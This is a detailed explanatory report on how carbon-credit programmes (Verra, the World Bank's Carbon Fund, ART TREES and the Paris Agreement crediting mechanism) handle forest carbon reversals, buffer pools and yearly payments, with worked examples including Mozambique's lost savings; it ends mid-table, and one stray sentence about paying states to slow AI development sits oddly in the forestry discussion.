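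The pool's credits also have to represent real carbon savings. *Embracing imperfection*, a 2025 paper on projects that receive too many credits, points out that buffer pools insure against physical losses, not miscalculated savings. Buffer credits come from the same projects as the credits on sale, so if Rimba Raya's reference level overstated the threat from oil palm, its 3.8 million buffer credits overstate the carbon saved. Using them to replace burned carbon would then cover less of the loss than it appears to.

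### Fire across carbon projects

Fires burned 2.7 million hectares inside carbon project boundaries, according to *State of Wildfires report shows 2.7 million HA burned in carbon project boundaries* (Marsh, 2026). That is about 57 times the area of Rimba Raya. The figure comes from *State of Wildfires 2025–2026* (2026), an annual scientific review that covers March 2025 to February 2026 and so leaves out the Borneo fires. Two of its authors work for BeZero Carbon, a company that rates carbon credits.

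The area burned is a poor guide to the number of credits lost, because some fires kill few trees and some of the land inside a project's boundary may never have earned credits. Still, this was a quiet year for fire worldwide, with the area burned 18% below the average for 2002 to 2024 and carbon emissions from fires at least 20% below average.

Canada's fire emissions were nearly three times their usual level in the same year. Verra's pool is worldwide, so it can spread the losses from a regional disaster like that more easily than California's can.

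The review also gives some reason to doubt Verra's climate factor, which can add no more than 40% to a risk. The review projects that fires of a given rarity in north-west Spain and Portugal will burn about 78% more land by the end of the century if emissions stay high. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because Verra's factor applies to points, not area, and Iberia is not in the tropics. But a single global ceiling will probably be too low in some places.

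### Stress tests and longer cover

ICVCM's working group wanted buffer pools to be stress-tested at least every five years, much as banks test whether they would survive a crisis. Several programmes already test their pools, but ICVCM doesn't require it. The group recommended a trial run with help from actuaries and finance experts, and suggested that programmes could publish their own results in the meantime. It would be useful for Verra to test its pool against an El Niño that burns Rimba Raya and Katingan in the same season, while Rimba Raya's credits are still on hold.

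Several members thought an independent body should run the tests, but the group left that open. Verra was a member, as were other programmes and developers with an interest in the outcome. ICVCM published the report without adopting its recommendations, and said in a footnote that it had no reason to think any pool was too small. Anderegg and colleagues published their study at about the same time.

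The group also wanted clearer rules on the evidence behind risk scores. ICVCM lets a programme either take at least 20% from every project or set contributions according to risk, and all but one of the programmes it has approved set them according to risk. These programmes measure risk in very different ways. One judges a developer's finances by when the project will break even, another by the developer's credit rating. The group suggested that scores for climate risk, for example, should rely on public or peer-reviewed data. Verra accepts such data for past fires but also allows surveys and documented local knowledge. Most members wanted programmes to update their scoring tools at least every five years, and Verra replaced version 4.0 of its tool after four.

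All the programmes that ICVCM has approved now meet its 40-year minimum for monitoring. The group asked ICVCM to consider counting the 40 years from the date of each credit rather than from the project's first crediting period. ICVCM had proposed this in 2022 but left it out of its rules. A credit issued in year 35 would then be covered until year 75. The developer would have to keep monitoring for decades after its last sale, and that monitoring would need funding.

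To extend cover further, the group suggested that a trust fund could take over after 40 years, or that all programmes could share one pool. A shared pool would be less exposed to a bad year in any one region, and it could outlast the registry that issued the credits. ICVCM plans to require every programme to arrange for its pool to keep running if the programme closes.

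## Government-run programmes under the World Bank and ART TREES

Verra and California credit individual forests, while jurisdictional programmes credit a whole country, state or province and pay its government. The World Bank's Forest Carbon Partnership Facility (FCPF) runs one such programme, buying credits from governments in developing countries through its Carbon Fund. The Architecture for REDD+ Transactions (ART) runs another, issuing credits under a standard called TREES. Mozambique, the first country the Carbon Fund paid, has since lost all the carbon savings it had earned credits for.

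### When a bad year counts as a reversal

The government adds up emissions from the whole area and compares them with the reference level. Under FCPF's *Buffer Guidelines* (2026), a reversal happens when the programme's total emission reductions since it began are lower than in the previous report. That happens only if emissions since that report exceed the reference level, so less clearing in one district can offset a fire in another.

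A hypothetical province has two districts and a reference level of 1,000 tonnes a year. In year 1 it emits 700 tonnes and earns 300 credits. The table shows what could happen in year 2.

| Year 2 | District A | District B | Total emissions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fire | 350 | 350 | 700 | 300 new credits |
| Fire in A | 600 | 350 | 950 | 50 new credits |
| Worse fire in A | 650 | 350 | 1,000 | No new credits, but no reversal |
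| Worse fire in A, more clearing in B | 650 | 450 | 1,100 | Reversal of 100 |
| Severe losses in both | 900 | 600 | 1,500 | Reversal of 300 |

In the second row, a fire releases 250 tonnes and nobody has to replace any credits. In the last row, emissions are 500 tonnes over the reference level, but the province has earned only 300 credits, so it can reverse only 300. FCPF calls the other 200 tonnes "non-performance", and nobody has to make up for them. Emissions over the reference level in the first year would not be a reversal either, because the province would have no credits to lose.

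The timing of reports also affects whether a reversal is recorded. If the province emits 1,100 tonnes in year 2 and 800 in year 3 and reports both years together, it shows a net saving of 100 tonnes, and the excess emissions in year 2 don't count as a reversal.

Mozambique's programme counts emissions from deforestation but not from damage to forest that remains standing, according to Aster Global's *Verification Report* (2026), the programme's latest audit. A fire that kills some trees but leaves enough for the land to qualify as forest would therefore not add to the emissions total.

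### The Carbon Fund's two reserves

Each time a government reports savings, it puts some of the credits into two reserves. One of these, the uncertainty buffer, covers measurement error. The government contributes nothing to it if the margin of error is 15% or less, and up to 15% of the credits if the margin is over 100%.

In an FCPF example, a programme reports 100 credits and sets 15 aside. Better measurements later show that it saved only 98 tonnes, but also qualify it for a lower set-aside rate of 12%. The fund cancels two of the 15 credits to correct the error, keeps 11.76 (12% of 98) and returns the remaining 1.24 to the programme. Governments therefore have a reason to improve their measurements, though they may lose credits if the new figures are much lower.

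The other reserve is a buffer pool for reversals, shared by all the programmes. The World Bank sets the risk rating after consulting the government, whereas Verra lets developers score their own projects. The table shows the possible scores and the ones Mozambique received.

| Risk | Possible points | Mozambique |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for every programme | 10 | 10 |
| Weak support from local people and other groups | 0, 5 or 10 | 10 |
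| Weak institutions or poor coordination | 0, 5 or 10 | 5 |
| No lasting remedy for the causes of clearing | 0, 3 or 5 | 5 |
| Fire, storms, drought and pests | 0, 3 or 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **10 to 40** | **35** |

Each point takes 1% of the credits left after the uncertainty deduction. For every 100 tonnes Mozambique saved, it put about six credits into the uncertainty buffer and about 33 into the pool, and could sell the other 61.

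Natural hazards can add only five points, however bad they are. In one of FCPF's examples, pests strike every 21 years on average and affect about 15% of the forest's carbon each time, which adds three points. The latest outbreak affected 41 million tonnes of carbon, or about 150 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If a tenth of that reached the atmosphere, it would be more than three times the emissions that Mozambique's programme avoided in its first three years.

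### How a government makes up a loss

After a reversal, the fund cancels credits in this order until it has covered the loss:

1. The programme's own contributions to the pool.
2. Its uncertainty buffer.
3. Any credits the government still holds and has not promised to a buyer.
4. Other programmes' contributions to the pool.

If the whole pool runs out, the purchase contract determines what happens next.

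In another of FCPF's examples, a programme's total savings fall from 80 tonnes to 70. The fund had bought half of the 80 credits, so it cancels only five credits, half of the loss. But the example uses a formula that FCPF replaced in January 2024. Under the current rules, the fund would cancel ten credits.

With the example's 20% risk rating and no uncertainty deduction, the programme would now have 16 credits in the pool, enough to cover the loss. The government then has to refill the pool. Because the loss used up more than half of its contributions, it can't sell new credits until it has replaced all ten. If it saves 30 tonnes in the next period, ten credits refill the pool, four more go in as the normal 20% contribution on the other 20, and it can sell the remaining 16.

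The terms are easier for smaller losses in the first two years. All new credits go towards the debt until the government has repaid half of it. The government can then sell up to 30% of new credits while it repays the rest.

At least a year before the purchase contract ends, the government must join another buffer pool that has a risk rating at least as high and will monitor reversals until the end of 2040. Its remaining buffer credits then move to that pool, or the fund cancels them if the government hasn't joined one. FCPF extended the monitoring end date from 2037 in March 2026, but a credit for a tonne saved in 2024 is still covered for only 16 years. The Carbon Fund has signed an agreement with ART to manage reversals after its contracts end, according to FCPF (2026).

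### Mozambique's lost savings

Mozambique's programme covers 5.3 million hectares of Zambézia province. The Carbon Fund agreed to pay up to US$50 million for 10 million tonnes of savings, according to FCPF's *Mozambique Country Profile* (2024). The figures in the table, in millions of tonnes, come from FCPF's *ER Monitoring Report* (2025) and Aster Global's audit.

| Period | Reference level | Emissions | Savings |
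|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2020 | 15.76 | 11.61 | 4.15 |
| 2021 | 5.25 | 11.33 | −6.07 |
| 2022 | 5.25 | 6.65 | −1.39 |
| **Total** | **26.27** | **29.58** | **−3.32** |

The fund made its first payment in October 2021, US$6.4 million for 1.28 million tonnes, according to a critical account on worldecology.info (2025). Emissions that year were more than twice the reference level.

The monitoring report attributes over 80% of the deforestation to shifting cultivation, in which farmers clear a patch of forest, use it for a few years and move on. Farmers were also growing more pigeon peas for export to Asia. The report speculates that people who lost work during the COVID-19 pandemic turned to farming, but its direct evidence is thin and comes mainly from interviews with farmers around one city.

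Mozambique's emissions in 2021 and 2022 were 7.46 million tonnes over the reference level. The country had earned only 4.15 million credits, so the reversal is capped at that number and nobody has to make up for the other 3.32 million tonnes.

Mozambique's risk rating was close to the maximum, yet its two reserves held only 1.62 million credits, enough to cover 39% of the reversal. The other 2.52 million must come from the government's unsold credits or from other countries' contributions.

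The government reported the loss in November 2023. In FCPF's *Addressing potential reversals from Mozambique's ER Program* (2023), the fund promised to cancel the necessary credits once an auditor had confirmed the figures. Aster Global confirmed them in January 2026 and wrote that 4,146,257 credits "need to be cancelled", but it did not say whether the fund had cancelled them.

FCPF introduced the cap and the duty to refill the pool in January 2024, less than two months after the government reported the loss. FCPF had already said it would apply whichever rules were in force when the audit finished. Mozambique's debt therefore depends partly on rules that did not exist when the farmers cleared the land.

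The government had received about US$7 million in two payments, according to FCPF. Under the buffer rules, it had to replace the cancelled buffer credits out of future savings but didn't have to return any of this money. The deadline was the end of its crediting period in December 2024, so only savings from 2023 and 2024 could count. To replace 4.15 million credits, it would have had to cut emissions to about 3.2 million tonnes a year, less than half the 2022 figure and below even the average for 2018 to 2020.

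### Contributions under ART TREES

ART asks for smaller contributions. *Inputs to the draft ART TREES 3.0 standard* (Schneider, Lauer and colleagues, 2025), written for the German research institute Oeko-Institut, reviews the rules. Under the draft, governments put between 5% and 25% of their credits into the buffer pool, and up to 30% after a reversal. Costa Rica, Ghana and Guyana had each proposed to contribute 5%, and Vietnam 15%.

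Governments can lower their rate by meeting certain conditions. The reviewers consider one of these a mere statement of intent that any country could provide. Another condition is that the area's emissions vary little from year to year. Schneider and colleagues think this test is sensible but want it to cover a longer period, perhaps 15 years.

At a 5% contribution rate, Mozambique would have set aside about 210,000 credits against a loss of 4.15 million. Even at 25%, the pool would have had to cover about three-quarters of the loss with other governments' credits.

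TREES has separate rules for places with a lot of forest and little deforestation. Past emissions there are so low that a normal reference level would leave almost nothing to credit. The draft therefore lets their governments raise the level by up to 0.05% of all the carbon in their forests each year, on the assumption that clearing would otherwise increase.

This also makes reversals less likely to register. Suppose a country's forests hold the equivalent of a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and it has been emitting 200,000 tonnes a year. The adjustment could raise its reference level to 700,000 tonnes. The country could then triple its emissions to 600,000 tonnes and still earn 100,000 credits. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2024 study of 310 such places, which found that deforestation fell below its past level in 43% of them.

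ICVCM's *M49_ART_TREES_v2.0_HFLD_2026* (2026) approved this type of credit conditionally. ART must stop automatically cutting a government's contribution by ten percentage points for having steady emissions, and must show that the contribution is large enough for the risk. Governments must provide evidence of a significant threat to the forest. They must also monitor and compensate for reversals for 20 years from the start of their first crediting period, half the minimum ICVCM sets for projects.

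Rainforest Foundation US reports that ART released the final version of TREES 3.0 in June 2026, and says the standard still gives governments wide discretion over several parts of their programmes. That month, FCPF (2026) scheduled a workshop on how Carbon Fund countries could move to the new standard.

### When a government leaves

A government can leave TREES at any time. ART then cancels the credits that the government put into the pool and stops monitoring the forest, as ICVCM's *Observations in Relation to Category Assessment Jurisdictional REDD+* (2026) explains. If the government contributed 5% of its credits, the cancelled credits cover only a twentieth of what it could later lose.

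The draft of TREES version 3.0 set a minimum stay only for credits sold under the UN's offset scheme for airlines, which requires 20 years. The draft set no penalty for failing to submit a monitoring report. Schneider and colleagues want ART to treat all of a government's credited savings as lost if it leaves the programme or misses a report.

ICVCM is more favourable. It concluded in an earlier assessment that the pool would build up enough credits to cover reversals in "plausible and practical scenarios". It also points out that if the pool can't cover a reversal, ART's terms require the government to make up the shortfall, if necessary by buying other credits. But Schneider and colleagues found nothing in the draft about what happens if the government refuses.

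Leaving the programme can be much cheaper than staying. Suppose a government has earned 10 million credits and put 500,000 of them into the buffer pool. A new administration then allows more clearing, which causes a reversal of 4 million tonnes. If the government reports the reversal and the pool can't cover it, the government could owe up to 3.5 million credits, or US$17.5 million at US$5 each. If it leaves before reporting the reversal, it gives up only the 500,000 buffer credits, which it couldn't have sold anyway. The government has a financial reason to stay only if it expects future sales to be worth more than the debt.

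A government that has cut its emissions may also want to leave TREES. The programme resets the reference level every five years to the average of the previous five, and the level can't normally rise. A government that cuts emissions from 1,000 tonnes a year to an average of 700 gets a reference level of 700 for the next period. If emissions then return to 900, it is 200 over its reference level, although it is still emitting less than when it joined. It can avoid this by not renewing.

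Fiji is leaving the Carbon Fund before receiving any money, so the fund has no payments to recover. The Fijian government decided to end a programme worth up to US$12.5 million after delays, concerns about governance and a failure to meet the fund's requirements, according to The Fiji Times' *World Bank-backed carbon programme set to end*.

### Political risk

Covering a large area reduces the risk that fires will cause a reversal. Suppose a province has 20 districts, a reference level of 1,000 tonnes a year and normal emissions of 800. Each district has a one in ten chance each year of a fire that releases 50 tonnes. On average two will burn, bringing the total to 900. At least five would have to burn in the same year to cause a reversal, and if the fires are independent, the chance of that is about 4%.

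If a new government stops enforcing its forest laws and emissions rise by 30% in every district, the total reaches 1,040 tonnes, which is a reversal even if nothing burns. Adding more districts doesn't help, because they all have the same government. Brazil shows that such a reversal can happen. Schneider and colleagues note that the country cut deforestation considerably, but clearing rose sharply again after political changes.

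A pool that covers many countries spreads this risk better, since an election in one rarely changes forest policy in another. It gives less protection against a pandemic or a rise in crop prices, which can increase clearing in many countries at once. It also uses credits from careful governments to cover the failures of others, which may discourage the careful ones from joining.

A buyer can do little to recover the loss directly. Ecuador's collection agency can pursue a landowner's savings, but a buyer has no such agency to collect from Ecuador. The Carbon Fund avoids this problem by taking credits that it already controls or that the government has yet to sell. The World Bank may have more influence than a private buyer because it also finances other projects in these countries. It funded four such projects in Mozambique's programme area, but emissions there still doubled.

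### Would a government protect the forest to keep being paid?

Unlike landowners, governments can change land laws, taxes and farm subsidies, decide where to build roads, and send police to stop illegal logging. ICVCM argues that the main causes of deforestation are therefore "in principle" within a government's control, and Brazil's earlier success supports this. A government also usually outlasts a project developer, and it may want to keep selling credits for decades.

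Governments may have little control in practice, even if they have it in principle. ICVCM's list of causes includes commodity prices, fires and droughts, which no government fully controls. In Mozambique, thousands of small farmers decide whether to clear land, and few of them may have gained much from the programme. According to FCPF, the government had passed on US$3.9 million, or about 74 cents for each hectare covered.

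The payments were also small for the government. Even if Mozambique had sold all 10 million tonnes, it would have earned about US$7 million a year over the seven-year crediting period, or 0.04% of its GDP. A minister would have little reason to confront farmers or logging companies for that amount. Much larger payments could make protecting the forest worthwhile, especially if they went to the people who decide whether to clear the land.

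The duty to refill the pool can also remove a government's incentive to protect its forest when it most needs one. After a large reversal, a government can't sell any credits until it has replaced all those it owes the pool. For Mozambique, that meant cutting emissions further than it ever had, with no income from new credits in the meantime. FCPF could let governments sell some of their new credits while they refill the pool. They would then have a reason to keep protecting the forest, but the pool would take longer to recover and other countries would carry the risk until it did.

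## The Paris Agreement crediting mechanism's rules on reversals

The Article 6.4 mechanism, also called the Paris Agreement Crediting Mechanism, is the UN's newest crediting programme and the successor to Kyoto's CDM. A Supervisory Body runs it with advice from a Methodological Expert Panel, and the UN climate secretariat keeps the registry. In October 2025 the Supervisory Body adopted rules on reversals that combine a buffer pool with duties to make up for credits already issued, instead of the temporary credits that Kyoto used for forests. A project that leaves the mechanism must make up for every credit it has ever earned, whereas a government that leaves ART TREES gives up only the credits it put into that programme's buffer pool.

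The rules are in two documents. The standard, UNFCCC's *Addressing non-permanence and reversals in mechanism methodologies*, took effect on 10 October 2025. It governs what goes into a methodology, the detailed rules for one type of project, such as planting trees or distributing efficient stoves. A companion note, UNFCCC's *Elements related to non-permanence and reversals for inclusion in relevant regulatory documents*, lists developers' duties. When the Supervisory Body approved the note, the secretariat still had to write those duties into the mechanism's other rules.

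### What counts as a reversal

The standard applies to any project whose stored carbon could later escape. It lists tree planting, reduced deforestation, peatland rewetting, soil carbon, biochar, carbon dioxide locked into concrete and carbon dioxide pumped underground. The Supervisory Body must still approve each type before projects of that type are eligible. The standard does not currently cover jurisdictional programmes.

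Burning less coal or oil carries no reversal risk under the standard, but closing an abandoned oil well does, because its gas would otherwise have leaked into the air.

While a project is earning credits, the developer measures reversals against the reference level, as in other programmes. After crediting ends, the developer compares the forest with what it held on the last day of the crediting period. The second comparison is much stricter for a project that slows deforestation without ending it. FAO's example forest starts with 160 tonnes and loses 3 tonnes a year instead of 5, so after 15 years it has earned 30 credits. If crediting stopped then and the forest kept losing 3 tonnes a year, each tonne lost would count as a reversal, and all 30 credits would be gone in ten years. Measured against the reference level, the forest would have saved 50 tonnes by then.

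### Who pays

A project's buffer contribution is:

**Buffer credits = gain in stored carbon × risk share**

The risk share comes from a separate tool, which the panel is still drafting. Suppose the share is 20%, and a project stores 1,020 tonnes more than its reference level but emits 20 tonnes from its vehicles. It earns 1,000 credits and puts 204 of them, equal to 20% of the 1,020 tonnes stored, into the pool. Another 50 go to a UN fund that helps poor countries adapt to climate change, and the mechanism cancels 20 so that the trade lowers total emissions slightly. The developer can sell the other 726.

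After any reversal, the secretariat cancels one pool credit for each credited tonne lost, starting with the project's own contributions. If the reversal was avoidable, the developer must then refill the pool with the same number of credits.

| Avoidable: developer refills the pool | Unavoidable: the pool bears the loss |
|---|---|
| Felling and other deliberate acts | Fire, storm, drought and pests |
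| Neglect or illegal acts, including after bankruptcy | War and terrorism |
| Failure to carry out the risk plan | New laws that prevent the developer from carrying out the plan |
| Missing reports | Illegal acts by outsiders that the developer had no legal means to control |

A loss from any cause that the developer left out of its risk assessment counts as avoidable unless the developer can justify an exception, so developers have a reason to list every possible risk. Bankruptcy also counts as avoidable, which leaves the debt with a company that can't pay it. Other projects' buffer credits will probably cover most such losses.

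The deadlines are shorter than California's. A developer must report a fire within 30 days of learning of it and submit verified figures within a year of the fire's end, compared with 23 months in California. The secretariat freezes the project's credits in the registry until the developer has settled the matter. If the secretariat hears about a fire that the developer hasn't reported, it can demand an explanation and publish the reply. The developer must use the upper end of the margin of error when calculating the loss, so less precise measurements increase the loss it has to cover.

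The UNFCCC has the strictest rule on missing monitoring reports. If a regular report is still missing 180 days after the secretariat has sent notice that it is late, the project counts as having lost all the carbon it was ever credited for. ICVCM's working group discussed the same rule for private programmes.

Leaving the mechanism costs just as much. In the ART TREES example, a government with 10 million credits could leave by giving up the 500,000 it had put into the pool. To leave the UN mechanism, a project of that size would have to give up its pool credits and also cancel 9.5 million others, which would cost US$47.5 million at US$5 each.

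These penalties are severe for a developer with money. But the main sanction for not paying is a freeze on the project's credits, which does little to deter a company that has already sold all its credits and can't earn more. Raising the debt above what the company owns doesn't deter it any further, as with a poor landowner in Ecuador.

### When a project may stop monitoring

Post-crediting monitoring begins the day after the last crediting period ends. The developer has to submit a short report every year and a full one at least every one to five years, depending on the methodology. There is no minimum number of years that applies to every project. Monitoring can end in four ways:

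- The period set in the methodology runs out.
- The developer cancels one credit for each credit the project earned for carbon that could still escape.
- An insurer or guarantor takes over the duties with the Supervisory Body's approval.
- The developer shows that the remaining risk of reversal is negligible.

Cancelling credits resembles replacing Kyoto's temporary credits, except that the seller has to pay. The cancelled credits can come from any project in the mechanism, including one with no reversal risk. Under the formula for the value of a delay, a developer who wants to leave 30 years from now must set aside 23% of today's credit price if credit prices stay flat and savings earn 5% a year, or 75% if prices rise 2% a year and savings earn 3%.

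Insurance is a less realistic option for now because private policies last only a few years and the Supervisory Body has not yet decided how much cover is enough.

A project passes the negligible-risk test if it would lose no more than a set percentage of all its credits over 100 years. The standard requires each methodology to specify that percentage, with guidance from the risk tool. A 5% limit would allow the forest to lose only about 0.05% of its credited carbon a year on average, and a 1% limit about 0.01%.

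Developers must use cautious assumptions and the unfavourable end of a 95% confidence interval. The secretariat invites public comments on each request, and a developer whose request fails must wait three years before trying again.

### The fight over the draft

In September 2025, the panel sent the Supervisory Body a draft, UNFCCC's *Addressing non-permanence and reversals*. IETA (2025), a trade association for carbon markets, joined 12 other organisations in urging the body to reject it. IETA said the draft would have excluded nature-based and land-based projects from the mechanism.

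The Supervisory Body split the draft into the standard and the companion note, and said that each methodology would need a sound scientific basis for the length of post-crediting monitoring. IETA welcomed the outcome as more balanced and pragmatic. Carbon Pulse's *PACM players gain new accommodations as pragmatism wins out* (2025) described it as concessions to the market.

In Carbon Pulse's *Carbon Market Integrity*, members of the Supervisory Body who also co-chair the panel argue for strict rules. They say a tonne claimed must equal a tonne proven "not only today but over the decades to come". On this view, monitoring has to last as long as the risk does, because a forest can still burn after its crediting period ends.

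The industry's objection is also serious, because a forest project has no new credits to sell after crediting ends and would have to pay for monitoring out of savings or other income. Few companies can credibly promise to do that for a century. If the monitoring duty keeps developers out, some forests that the mechanism could have paid for may be cleared.

The adopted rules leave the main points of this dispute to the methodologies. Each one must settle:

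- how long monitoring lasts after crediting
- what percentage loss counts as negligible
- how often developers submit full monitoring reports
- how to detect losses and divide them into avoidable and unavoidable

People are therefore likely to have the same argument over every forest methodology. Requiring only 20 years of monitoring could leave buyers without cover while the trees are still at risk, but requiring 100 might attract no projects. Those who propose a methodology may also want to use it, which gives them a reason to ask for the shorter period.

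### The draft risk tool

In June 2026 the panel published a draft of UNFCCC's *Reversal Risk Assessment*, the tool that calculates the risk share. Its figures for fire, drought, pests and other natural risks come from extending the method that Wu and colleagues used for US forests to the rest of the world.

The calculation divides the world's forests into squares 8 kilometres wide. For each square, it combines the carbon in the forest, satellite records of past events that destroyed stands of trees, and published estimates of how much carbon such events release. It then projects losses over 100 years under a changing climate and averages them across the squares in each province, country and region. The modellers tried nine sets of assumptions about disturbances and two about emissions. The panel chose a central set and the lower-emission scenario, in which the world is 2.1°C to 3.5°C warmer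 by the end of the century than in the late 1800s.

The table compares some of the national figures with what other programmes ask for.

| Country | Wildfire | Other natural risks | Total | Contribution elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozambique | 0.1% | 7.9% | 8.0% | 5 points for natural risks in the Carbon Fund |
| Ghana | 0.0% | 13.2% | 13.2% | 5% for all risks, proposed under ART TREES |
| Costa Rica | 1.3% | 24.7% | 26.0% | 5% for all risks, proposed under ART TREES |
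| Indonesia | 2.4% | 24.2% | 26.6% | About 11% for all risks at Rimba Raya |
| Vietnam | 0.3% | 28.0% | 28.3% | 15% for all risks, proposed under ART TREES |
| Guyana | 6.7% | 34.9% | 41.6% | 5% for all risks, proposed under ART TREES |

The comparison is rough because the UN figures span a century, while ART and the Carbon Fund promise cover for much shorter periods and let a country offset a fire in one place with less clearing in another. But the gap is large, and the UN figures don't yet include any losses caused by people. The panel looked for the data and methods behind other programmes' natural-risk scores and found none that were explicit.

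National averages can also understate the risk at particular sites. Indonesia's wildfire figure is 2.4% over a century, yet fires burned a quarter of Rimba Raya in one season.

Some of the provincial figures appear to be wrong. Colombia's Amazonas has the same two values as Brazil's Amazonas, and Cameroon's Est and Sud-Ouest regions match the regions with those names in Burkina Faso, a much drier country. Most likely, someone matched the data by name without checking the country. The listed risk for Cameroon's Est is 2.9%, compared with 25.2% for Cameroon as a whole, so a project there would contribute far too little to the buffer pool.

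The figures also suggest that forests would find the negligible-risk test hard to pass. If a methodology set the limit at 5%, the natural risks alone would be too high in every listed country except Botswana, Somalia, Namibia and Zimbabwe. No country would pass at 2.5%. Individual forests can be safer than their country's average, and the panel may use other methods for forest projects. Still, IETA has a point that a strict test would keep many forests out, or at least keep their owners monitoring indefinitely. It would do so because forests in most countries are likely to lose more than a negligible share of their carbon.

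### Why cookstoves come first

The first version of the tool covers only projects that reduce the use of wood cut faster than it grows back. Most distribute efficient cookstoves. The panel started with them because many stove projects are waiting to move from the CDM. The new mechanism's first credits went to a clean-cooking project, which received roughly 40% fewer credits than it would have under the CDM, according to UNFCCC's *UN carbon market approves first‑ever issuance of credits under the Paris Agreement*.

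A stove project stores its carbon in trees that people no longer cut for firewood, which may stand on public land several kilometres from the kitchens. Neither the developer nor the households control the forest, and nobody can tell how much of any change in it is due to the stoves. When all of these conditions hold, the standard lets a methodology replace the usual duties to monitor the carbon and make up for reversals.

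The panel expects stove methodologies to use this exemption and to have the mechanism cancel the buffer credits immediately. In Myanmar, where the natural risk is 26.8%, a project that saved 1,000 tonnes of carbon in trees would lose 268 credits at the start and owe nothing later. The pool would never hold those credits, so this is in effect a deduction from issuance, like the 5% that Australia takes from its storage projects. The lack of incentive to keep the trees matters less here because the people paid don't control the forest.

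The panel points out that errors in its risk figures can't exhaust the pool in these cases, because the pool will never have to cover the losses. But if forests in Myanmar lose 40% of the saved carbon instead of 26.8%, the extra carbon will still enter the atmosphere, and nobody will have to measure it or make up for it.

### No basis for forecasting what people will do

The draft has columns for human-caused risk in every country and province, but they are all blank. These risks include bankruptcy, rising land prices, changes in the law, crime and war. The panel was "unable to identify any peer-reviewed studies or other analytical literature" that gave a clear basis for projecting them or for estimating how much precautions reduce them.

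UNFCCC's *Tool* (2026), a set of slides, lists two ways to fill the gap that a smaller group from the panel considered before the June meeting. One was to set human-caused risk at zero, assuming that the model used to estimate overcutting of firewood already captures it. The other was to rely on expert judgement. The panel adopted neither in the draft and asked the public what the numbers should be and how to justify them.

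Zero would be convenient but hard to defend. The model may well capture people cutting more wood, but it is less likely to account for a war or a new land law.

The choice could matter more than all the work on natural risks. Groom and Venmans surveyed the evidence and put the risk of cancelled contracts and political upheaval at 1% to 4% a year. The table shows how different yearly rates would affect the Myanmar project if they lasted a century. Like the draft, it adds the two risks together and caps the total at 100%.

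| Human-caused loss a year | Loss in 100 years | Credits cancelled | Credits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 268 | 732 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 363 | 637 |
| 0.5% | 39.4% | 662 | 338 |
| 1% | 63.4% | 902 | 98 |
| 4% | 98.3% | 1,000 | 0 |

The last two rows are probably too pessimistic, because a forest can survive a cancelled contract or a change of government. But they show that this one number could plausibly range from a modest discount to no credits.

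Fires are easier to forecast than government actions because satellites have recorded many fires, and their physical causes change fairly slowly. A country has only one government at a time, and its record may be little help in predicting what the next one will do, as happened in Brazil.

Other programmes, including California's and the Carbon Fund, put numbers on these risks anyway. The panel's search suggests that these numbers rest more on judgement than on data, though it doesn't prove them wrong. Some evidence exists for parts of the problem. For example, default rates for companies with different credit ratings measure how likely a company is to fail, but not what happens to the forest afterwards.

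The panel also asked whether natural and human-caused risks should be added together. If the two are independent, adding them slightly overstates the expected loss, because a forest that has burned down can't also be cleared. Risks of 25% and 20% combine to 40%, not 45%. The more serious problem is that one risk can cause the other, for example when a developer in legal trouble stops paying for fire patrols. A fire risk calculated from the satellite record for a whole country would not include this effect.

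### Where the tool stands

The panel planned to revise the draft after the public consultation and then recommend it to the Supervisory Body. *New Rules, Old Questions* (Arias, Kumbar and Yang, 2026), an article for the campaign group Global Forest Coalition, reports that the body approved two cookstove methodologies on 9 October 2026. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether the body has also adopted the risk tool.

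More than 130 civil society groups had by then called for suspending the mechanism's credits over human rights and carbon accounting. Arias and colleagues doubt that stoves save as much forest as they are credited with saving, since families also burn deadwood and farm waste and may keep using their old stoves. A buffer deduction doesn't address that problem, because it covers only carbon that the project saved and that later escapes.

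The panel is working on versions of the tool for forestry, biochar and underground storage. Until the forestry version is ready, a forest project has no approved way to calculate its buffer contribution. When the first forest projects join, the pool may also contain little besides their own credits, because the mechanism would already have cancelled the contributions from cookstoves.

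## Yearly payments, and what happened to forests when payments stopped

Most carbon programmes sell a credit once and then try to insure it against forest loss for decades. A buyer can avoid this by paying each year only for forest that is still standing. Ecuador's Socio Bosque pays landowners this way and requires those who leave early to make repayments. A funder could likewise pay a state for each year it holds back on AI development.

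### What the buyer risks

Suppose a hectare of forest holds 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A company could buy 500 credits at $5 each, for $2,500, or it could pay the owner $125 at the end of each year if the trees are still there. The yearly payment is 5% of $2,500. This is close to the value of one year of storage under the formula for the value of a delay, if the discount rate is 5% and carbon prices stay flat.

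If the owner clears the hectare after six years, the company that paid yearly has paid $750 for six years of storage, while the company that bought credits has paid $2,500 and must hope that a buffer pool or the owner will cover the loss. With yearly payments, nobody has to forecast a century of fires and bankruptcies, or monitor the forest after the last payment.

The forest itself is at greater risk. An owner who is paid $125 a year to keep the trees and could earn $100 from crops will keep them. If crop prices rise by half, farming brings in $150 and the owner earns more by clearing. An owner who doesn't have to repay past payments gives up only future ones, and few of those remain near the end of a programme.

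Funders also run out of money. Mexico cut the budget of its national payment programme from over $50 million in 2016 to less than $16 million in 2017, according to the World Bank's *Evaluating the permanence of forest conservation following the end of payments* (2018). The area enrolled each year, including renewals, fell from almost 600,000 hectares to less than 170,000.

### Three outcomes

Suppose the owners in a district have 1,000 hectares of forest and clear 50 a year. A programme pays them for four years, during which they clear only 20 a year, and then it closes.

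Protection may last, so that owners go on clearing 20 hectares a year:

| Hectares left at the end of year | 0 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 1,000 | 800 | 700 | 600 | 500 |
| Payments in years 1 to 4 | 1,000 | 920 | 880 | 840 | 800 |
| Extra forest | 0 | 120 | 180 | 240 | 300 |

Clearing may return to its old rate of 50 hectares a year, which leaves the earlier saving intact:

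| Hectares left at the end of year | 0 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 1,000 | 800 | 700 | 600 | 500 |
| Payments in years 1 to 4 | 1,000 | 920 | 820 | 720 | 620 |
| Extra forest | 0 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

Or clearing may speed up, here to 80 hectares a year, until the owners have caught up:

| Hectares left at the end of year | 0 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
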